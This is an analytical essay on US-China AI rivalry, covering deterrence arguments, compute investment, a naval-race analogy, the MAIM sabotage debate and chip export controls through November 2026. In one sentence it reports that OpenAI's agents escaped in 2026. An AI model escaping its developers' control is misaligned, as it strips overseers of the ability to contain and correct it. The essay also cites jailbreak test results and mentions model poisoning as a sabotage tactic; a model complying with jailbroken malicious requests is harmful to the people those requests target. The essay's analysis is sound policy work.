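However, domestic rules have a poor record so far of calming rivals. China published its 2023 measures, but in 2025 an adviser to the American president still wrote as if they didn't exist. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and revisions to its rules, since its internal debates are closed to them. Chinese officials can follow American debates much more easily, but in late 2026 they would learn that the companies want to slow down, the president opposes a law, and nearly everyone involved wants America to stay ahead.

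## Building domestic capacity as a way to security

People who want a country to stay ahead in AI give two reasons. The deterrence argument is that a rival facing far superior AI won't dare to attack and may stop trying to compete. The safety-margin argument, which Leopold Aschenbrenner makes, is that a long lead gives a country time to make its AI safe. Anthropic makes both arguments in *2028*. It calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and warns that if Chinese laboratories catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures. The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months.

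### What each argument assumes

Deterrence through superior capacity works only if:

- The extra AI gives a country real power over its rival.
- The rival gives up or accepts second place instead of matching the build-up.
- The rival doesn't attack while it still can.
- The rival can't steal or copy the lead.

A safety margin also disappears if a rival can steal the lead. Even a secure lead provides a margin only if the leader knows how far ahead it is and uses the time for safety instead of pulling further ahead.

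A country can't use the same lead both to slow down and to deter rivals. Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. If they used up a 12-month lead, American and Chinese models would end up equally good, and deterrence would have to depend on something other than better models, such as the nine-to-one advantage in compute that Parrack relies on.

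It is also unclear what a country must lead in. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) notes that one country could have the best model for difficult mathematics while the other had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories and trained crews. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by enabling cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from.

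### What the United States and China are building

Neither the United States nor China has put its AI effort into a single programme. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. But Washington's largest direct spending has gone to chip factories and uncrewed weapons, while private companies pay for most data centres. Beijing relies more on state investment funds. The table lists some of the largest programmes, with the sums announced at launch.

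| Programme | Money | Stated aim | Military part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act (US, 2022) | $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories | Make more chips in America | $2 billion for defence research, plus about $3 billion of the factory money for secure military chips |
| Stargate (US, 2025) | Up to $500 billion over four years, from private investors | Build data centres for OpenAI | No separate part, though OpenAI promised benefits for national security |
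| Pentagon budget request for autonomous systems (US, fiscal 2026) | $13.4 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, with software to connect them | All |
| "Big Fund", third phase (China, 2024) | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) | Build up the domestic chip industry | Not published |
| National AI investment fund (China, 2025) | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Finance AI companies, especially young ones | Not published |
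| AI+ Initiative (China, 2025) | No single budget | Bring AI agents and smart devices to 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 | Mainly a civilian plan |

Public money is a small part of the American build-up. Spread over five years, the CHIPS Act comes to about $10.5 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the $650 billion in AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026. In 2024, the AI Now Institute described a common pattern in which a government creates a profitable market for private firms and bears most of the risk itself. It also noted that the CHIPS Act was originally meant to help many industries, of which AI was only one, and that demand for chips after ChatGPT gave the spending new momentum. Some of this investment would therefore have happened without fear of China.

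Besides funding their own AI, armed forces buy AI that civilian investors have paid to develop. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China's army buys commercial models too. Anthropic reports that the army has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles and to support hacking, and expects it to field new abilities of this kind within weeks. Neither government can therefore judge the other's military AI from its defence budget.

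### How a perceived gap becomes a race

Programmes like these can feed on each other. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, map the process in a causal-loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how a change in one quantity affects others. Their diagram starts with the racks of chips in a data centre and works up to a country's total compute. In outline, the competition runs as follows:

1. A government compares its AI capacity with what it wants or with what its rival has, and sees a gap.
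2. It invests in chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers.
3. The new capacity arrives after a delay, which differs from one input to another.
4. The added capacity makes the country more powerful and narrows its gap.
5. The rival sees a gap of its own. It invests too, or tries to damage the first country's supplies.

If a country didn't compare itself with others, its investment would level off once it had met its own needs. But when two countries measure themselves against each other, any investment that closes one country's gap creates a new one for the other to close.

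Delays can make this much worse. In an invented example, Country A has 100 units of compute and Country B has 130. Each wants only to match the other, and building takes three years. Every year, a country that is behind orders enough units to close the current gap, ignoring those it has already ordered.

| Year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 190 | 130 |
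| 8 | 190 | 220 |
| 10 | 190 | 310 |

A orders 30 units in each of the first three years. The first delivery brings A level with B, but the 60 units still on order then take it well past B. B then makes the same mistake on a larger scale. If A had counted its earlier orders, it would have ordered 30 units once and stopped at 130. A well-run government would count them, but in the United States several companies order separately, and neither government can see everything its rival has under construction.

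The United States and China also face different shortages. China has plenty of cheap energy but too few chips, while Clancy and Naugle note that a country with many chips may lack the electricity or water to run them. American officials looking at power supplies and Chinese officials looking at chips could each sincerely conclude that their own country is behind.

Clancy and Naugle expect growth to slow once a country runs out of such inputs at home and abroad. This is a hypothesis, because they have not yet simulated their diagram, which they call preliminary. The diagram identifies ways a race could start but can't show how fast it would go or whether the rival would give up.

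### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany's naval buildup is one historical test of whether rivals give up. In 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of Germany's naval office, persuaded parliament to approve a fleet of 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the target to 38. Tirpitz didn't expect to equal the British navy, but he argued in his "risk theory" that Germany needed only enough ships to make a war too dangerous for Britain, which might win but would then be too weak to face France and Russia. He expected Britain to avoid a fight and treat Germany with more respect. Further laws in 1906, 1908 and 1912 added ships and sped up the replacement of old ones.

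Britain responded by building more. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than earlier ones that it made them obsolete. Because most of the obsolete ships were British, Germany could compete in building the new type from a nearly level start. However, the change also raised the price of a German battleship from about 24 million marks to 37 million.

In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up battleship construction. They warned that Germany would probably have 17 dreadnoughts, and possibly 21, by the spring of 1912, and Britain ordered eight in a single year. Germany had nine by then, so the British estimate was nearly double the true figure, even though battleships are far easier to count than AI systems.

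| Year | German naval budget | British naval budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | £7.4 million | £29.2 million | £21.8 million |
| 1910 | £20.6 million | £40.4 million | £19.8 million |
| 1914 | £22.4 million | £47.4 million | £25.0 million |

German spending tripled in fourteen years, yet the gap with Britain widened. Between 1900 and 1910 the German budget grew by about 11 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, which is close to Wallace's threshold for an arms race. Britain's budget grew by only about 3 percent a year, but Britain stayed ahead because it had started with a much larger budget. By 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and similar large ships, and Germany had 17.

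From 1912, Germany began building two or three large ships a year instead of four. One reason was that its government struggled to raise taxes. A dispute over how to cover its deficits, which the fleet had helped to create, contributed to the fall of Chancellor Bülow in 1909. Britain, by contrast, paid for its ships partly through higher taxes on income and land. The other reason was that German generals wanted more soldiers as Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan. Naval spending fell from about 55 percent of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913.

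The naval race gives the deterrence argument some support, because a country that could spend more persuaded its rival to stop trying to catch up. But this took more than a decade, and Germany's fear of Russia probably did as much as British shipbuilding. The money Germany saved on its navy helped pay for a larger army, while France and Russia were expanding theirs. Tirpitz's attempt at deterrence failed. He expected the threat from France and Russia to make Britain cautious, but Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, so they were no longer its likely enemies.

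Historians disagree about how far the German fleet caused that change. The traditional view is that it drove Britain towards France and Russia. Revisionists such as Keith Wilson and Niall Ferguson put more weight on Britain's need to protect its empire from those two powers, and think British leaders exaggerated the German threat. But Matthew Seligmann argues that the British navy was seriously planning for war with Germany from early in the century. Historians also dispute whether the race helped cause the First World War, since it had eased by 1912 and the crisis of July 1914 began in the Balkans.

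Historians also dispute Germany's motives. Volker Berghahn argues that Tirpitz and the Kaiser wanted the fleet partly to rally the middle classes behind the monarchy and against the socialists. If so, part of the build-up was not a reaction to Britain, and British shipbuilding could have influenced that part only indirectly. The same may be true of AI programmes supported mainly by companies that profit from them.

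The United States today resembles Britain during its naval race with Germany in having the larger budget and the head start. But unlike dreadnoughts, AI models can help design their successors, so rivals have reason to fear that a lead of a few months could become permanent. Developers can also copy a model by asking it questions, which was impossible with a battleship.

### Would the leader use its time, and could it keep its lead?

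Anthropic gives some evidence that it matters which country leads. By 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's testers at CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that American companies took more care to prevent misuse, but not that their lead was the reason. OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, when the United States was about half a year ahead.

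The safety-margin argument tends to treat a country as a single laboratory. Suppose the best American model were 18 months ahead of the best Chinese one, but only three weeks ahead of the next American company's. The leading company could pause for only three weeks before a competitor caught up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the winner's caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival in any country. To use a national lead for safety, the government would have to bind all its companies to a common pace, as Amodei proposes, or let them agree on one. Building more data centres would not be enough, so this argument for expansion also requires regulation.

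The lead could also be stolen, as Parrack warns. Wildeford and Delaney judge in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, training a model on a better one's answers. It wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. Anthropic has a commercial interest, but The Next Web reports that three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in September 2026.

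Compute is much harder to steal in large amounts than models are, although American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it widely and to develop the next one. Model theft therefore threatens a safety margin, which depends on having better models, more than it threatens a deterrent based on how much AI a country can run.

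According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, China's commerce ministry has already rejected a plan of this kind. In the essay proposing it, Amodei called for slower development and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment.

### The sabotage argument

A rival that cannot match or steal a country's lead in AI might try to destroy it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that any bid to dominate the world through superintelligence would provoke sabotage. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

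Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into steps. Superintelligence would let the first country to build it dominate all the others. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather slow down than fight China. Both would therefore hold back. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or "model poisoning" (corrupting a model during training). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) counts destroying data centres or chip supplies among the most extreme forms of sabotage.

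If this is right, a larger lead partly undermines deterrence, because it gives the rival a stronger reason to attack before it is too late. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort.

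Data centres are vulnerable to attack. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and customers in the region lost service. Clancy and Naugle recount that Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates, though no attack followed. But Iran was already at war and hit buildings close to its own coast, whereas China would have to attack the American mainland during peacetime.

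For this reason, many critics doubt that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks might fail, since companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Such attacks could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

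Other critics ask when a country would act. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI improves in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies a war. Rivals would also have to know how far each other's research had come, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of the idea admit. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and strike by mistake.

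Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country crosses a recognisable line when it lets AI carry out AI research with no human involvement. They cite projections that getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act. They do not think the line has to be exact, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used one to shut down its power grid. They also argue that the risk of mistaken attacks comes from racing to superintelligence, and would exist even if nobody had named it.

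That last point is convincing, but the proposed line is harder to see than they suggest, because AI already helps to build its successors. A laboratory could hand over the remaining human tasks to AI one at a time, using the same buildings and chips, so an outside observer might not notice when it crossed the line.

Even a working standoff might not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defences against hacking and covert sabotage became very good, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence gets the logic backwards, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made attacking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on threats to attack first.

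Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers, and China would not be. The other targets that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists were Nazi Germany, a wartime enemy, and North Korea, a much weaker state.

The critics are probably right that threats of sabotage would not reliably keep the peace. But a country seeking dominance would still be at risk, because a rival could attack out of fear even if the attack was unlikely to succeed.

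### Which investments alarm a rival

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" instead of threats of sabotage. The United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI. Each would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, gather better intelligence on the other's progress and, above all, make its own society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could disarm the other. If AI research suddenly accelerated, staying roughly level would be much harder and his plan would offer less protection.

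The plan still suggests a useful way to compare investments, by whether they would help a country survive an attack or overpower its rival.

| Investment | Main benefit | Likely effect on a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws in hospitals, banks and power grids | Fewer successful attacks, whoever the attacker is | Little alarm, though the same models can find flaws in the rival's systems |
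| Backup power and spare compute for essential services | Services survive a strike or a cut-off | Little alarm if the amount is limited |
| AI for schools, farms and factories | Higher output | Economic pressure more than military fear |
| Better protection of trained models | Less theft, including by terrorists | Some alarm, because the lead would last longer |
| Very large data centres for automated AI research | Faster progress | Fear of a sudden and lasting lead |
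| Autonomous weapons, or AI that finds nuclear submarines | Military advantage | Direct alarm |

These categories are clearest for software fixes and weapons, and least clear for data centres, which look much the same from outside whatever they are for. Size is a better clue to their purpose. A state that wants only to keep its hospitals running can publish how much compute this takes, so that outsiders can compare it with the number of patients. But a state will find it harder to persuade a rival that it wants only to protect itself if it keeps building long after meeting such needs.

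Experts disagree about whether to fortify data centres. Mazarr would conceal, disperse and harden them so that nobody could expect to destroy them in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid any hardening that a rival might interpret as a drastic escalation. The right choice may depend on what a data centre does. Protecting one that runs a national payment system threatens nobody, but moving automated AI research to a secret underground site would look like preparing to seek dominance. Stronger walls, air defence and backup power would make even a research site safer without hiding it. Concealment would do more harm, because the rival would have to guess about the research it fears most.

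New chip factories in America would leave the country less exposed if a war closed those in Taiwan, and could reduce the value of seizing the island. But they would also produce chips for the Pentagon and for automated AI research, and might weaken America's reasons for defending Taiwan.

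## Export controls on chips, computing and models

The United States tries to stay ahead in AI both by building more than its rivals and by stopping them from building. Its export controls aim to keep China short of compute, and supporters hope the resulting lead will give American companies time to be careful. Critics say the controls provoke retaliation, convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold it down, and push China to make its own chips. Much of this dispute depends on how much compute the controls actually deny China, and they had a very large gap until November 2026.

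### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists technologies that companies may not send to certain countries without a licence. For AI, these are mainly advanced chips, the servers that contain them, the fast memory they need and the machines that make them. The controls also cover goods that foreign firms make with American technology, so Washington can restrict chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A separate Entity List names companies and institutions that BIS considers risky, and sellers need a licence to supply them. The list has not always worked, as Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

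BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

A licence requirement can amount to a ban or to a formality, depending on how officials judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse nearly all of them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for customers in China who wanted the H200 or similar chips, with scores below 21,000. Sellers had to meet several conditions:

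- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, for example, it could have sent China up to one million. On paper, the rule also made H200s easier for Chinese companies to get at home than abroad, because a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still faced the presumption of denial.

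American policy has changed direction several times. The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on AI chips and chip-making machines in October 2022, and a year later it changed the performance thresholds and extended the controls to more technologies. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) expanded the controls on foreign-made goods and put many more Chinese companies on the Entity List. The following month, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a control on the weights, or learned numbers, of some closed AI models. In April 2025, the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for that market, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the worldwide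 licensing system. In 2026 it made H200 sales possible, then briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and in November tightened the chip rules again.

### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Smugglers usually buy chips in a country where the sale is legal and then move them to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, looks for traces of this in trade statistics. Taiwan records where a shipment is going next, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. By value, China reports receiving 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there.

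Legal sales account for some of that difference, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. They calculate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate was 660,000, though it covers only up to the end of 2025.

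Chinese companies could also get American computing power legally by renting it. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley Rein. Chinese developers that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected rented capacity abroad to supply almost a third of China's most advanced computing power.

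Chip controls don't stop distillation, because only text crosses the border. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This lets it benefit from years of experiments that it didn't have to run. But the developer still needs chips to train its model and serve customers, and its model can learn only what the answers reveal.

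Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. The more Chinese developers rely on it, the less the United States can protect its lead in models, as opposed to compute, by tightening chip controls. Anthropic wants the US government to act against both the chip trade and distillation.

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

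Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, became the best-known example of these gaps. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, describes how an inactive offshoot of a Chinese gaming business became one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips within three years. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* estimates that 240,000 banned chips reached China, mostly H100s and H200s. If the $7.5 billion paid for those chips, they cost about $31,000 each, a plausible price. Megaspeed alone would then account for more than a third of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling.

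No court has confirmed these figures, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department then delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

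The case became a political scandal in early November 2026, when leaks revealed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom reports described as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Two of President Trump's technology advisers, Elon Musk and David Sacks, cast doubt on the spying allegation. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved the same day to blacklist Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place.

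By then, the administration had issued a much broader rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called their role unprecedented.

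BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. Data centres that share their work over a network count together towards this threshold. The rule also applies if an owner starts serving these companies after buying the chips. Data centres that already provide them with this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

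To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires sellers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. It will make it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. At the same time, BIS formally repealed most of the January 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

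The rule leaves some openings. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s at each of thirty unconnected data centres that served no other Chinese customer, giving it 21,000 chips without any site crossing the threshold. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model, because chips working on the same model must exchange data constantly, but they could run finished models for customers. Chinese companies are also still allowed to use rented chips for systems that recommend content, and nobody outside a data centre can easily tell whether its chips are ranking videos or training a new model. They can also still rent chips inside the United States, where Washington can inspect data centres or cut off their customers, so the rule may move much of this business to places Washington can supervise instead of ending it.

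Its first effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects.

### China's response

The day after BIS filed the rule, China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" and accused the United States of breaking an understanding between the two governments. The commerce ministry complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

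*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States and China had an unwritten bargain under which Washington would add no new technology controls and China would keep supplying critical minerals. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, so it could retaliate within days by letting the suspension end.

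China already had a record of retaliating this way. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, lists bans on critical minerals and rare earths among the harmful effects of the controls up to May 2025. A shortage of these materials can stop production at American companies outside the AI industry, including electric car makers. Washington would then have to weigh the benefit of keeping chips from China against the damage to its own economy, and might later relax the controls as a result.

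### The case for controls

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chip-making machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. He hopes membership of this coalition would eventually become attractive enough to draw in the rest of the world.

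For export controls to allow more time for caution, progress in AI must depend heavily on compute, the controls must keep China from getting much of it, Chinese factories must be unable to fill the shortage soon, and American companies must use some of their lead to work on safety. The first condition is the best supported. But Chan attributes China's shortage partly to limited capital, so some of it would exist even without controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

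There is also good evidence that China can't yet make up the difference. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected the ratio to reach as much as 17 by 2027. China also makes far fewer advanced chips. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000, at most 2.3 percent of the American total.

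The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that when chips are scarce, each one sent to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. The January rule tried to prevent this by making sellers show that their exports would not disrupt American orders.

The last condition is the weakest, because controls on chip sales to China do not slow competition between American companies. Amodei therefore wants pacing as well.

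Congress may soon tighten the controls further through several bills listed in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to sell China fewer chip-making machines. Amodei supports OVERWATCH and MATCH. Tracking would do the most to stop smuggling, which the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, considers a central weakness of the policy.

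### Self-reliance and other objections

MacCarthy opposes the controls. He writes that Chinese officials don't want to depend on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and that they would accept weaker chips for a while to avoid permanent dependence. In his view, the controls therefore only help Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency. According to Rhodium Group, Huang, whose company would profit from the sales, makes a related argument that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

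The two arguments are hard to reconcile. Huang's strategy works only if selling chips to China persuades it to keep buying them. If MacCarthy is right that Beijing has already decided against dependence, American sales won't change its mind but will give Chinese laboratories more compute while domestic factories catch up. Events in 2026 fit MacCarthy's description better, since Beijing steered companies towards Huawei's chips even after Washington had agreed to H200 sales. But they also weaken his conclusion, because a government that wants self-reliance whatever Washington does may not need controls to spur it on.

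Controls could still speed up the campaign by forcing private Chinese companies to take part in it. A company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, and Huawei then has fewer customers to help it improve. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a halt in H200 shipments has led some companies to rethink how they run AI models. An expert cited in the article expects a long halt to speed up the switch to domestic chips.

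China's progress so far has been uneven. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, raised its monthly capacity by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, from about 1.02 million wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) to 1.12 million. That capacity includes simple chips as well as advanced ones. Another expert in the article says that the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto the wafers, are still a bottleneck, and he thinks the gap with the best American models could last "for quite some time". Such admissions in a state newspaper are fairly strong evidence that the controls are working in the short term.

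Triolo argues that the controls have the wrong target because China's leading AI companies are civilian and no government would let its military process sensitive data in a foreign data centre. The second point is probably right, but overseas compute could still have military value. A civilian company could train a model on rented chips in Malaysia and publish it, and the Chinese army could then run it on its own machines. The army already uses DeepSeek's models, according to Anthropic.

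His worry about cooperation is harder to dismiss. No worldwide safety standard can work without China, and he fears that a policy of holding China back will prevent one. He notes that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". MacCarthy, writing before the November rule, was less pessimistic and expected talks on AI safety to go ahead despite the scandal.

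Controls may also persuade Chinese leaders that American intentions are hostile. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations show how this could cancel the controls' benefit. Suppose two countries settle at 2 units of arms each, as in the example where both react mildly. If controls make arms 50 percent more burdensome for the second country (b rises from 1 to 1.5), it settles at 1.2 units and the first country at 1.6. But if the controls also double the second country's fear (l rises from 0.5 to 1), both return to 2 units, and any greater fear leaves them with more arms than before. The numbers are invented, but they show that a control can make AI more expensive for China without reducing the arms that either side builds.

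### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

In a Rhodium Group analysis published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate how two American policies would affect the compute gap. They compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips rented abroad.

In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips only through the largest American cloud companies. In the strict enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress stop smuggling, tightly limit remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Both assume that Washington closes the unregulated routes. The results for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

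| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 (6 to 1 without it) | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese production grows slowly regardless of US policy, the gap in 2030 is 17 to 1 under strict enforcement and 5 to 1 under the transactional policy. If production grows quickly regardless, the gap is 5 to 1 under strict enforcement and 3 to 1 under the transactional policy. But if, as the self-reliance objection implies, strict enforcement itself caused production to grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the gap would be 5 to 1 under both policies. The United States would then have given up the revenue and strained its relations with China for an advantage that lasted only a few years.

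Those few years could still matter a great deal. Goujon and Reynolds argue that the choice depends on whether full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If it came in 2027 and was decisive, a 12-to-1 gap that year would matter more than anything that happened by 2030. If its effects were gradual, the size and quality of China's chip industry in 2030 would matter more.

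They expect neither scenario to come about in full. Fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence inside the White House will probably stop the United States from committing to either policy, while China continues towards self-reliance. The United States could then face some of the drawbacks of both policies. It would give China a reason to retaliate and build its own industry, but would not restrict China's compute enough to secure a large American lead.

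### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies ran a much older system of controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including most of NATO and Japan. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced civilian technology to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members made decisions unanimously, and each enforced the lists under its own laws until the committee closed in 1994.

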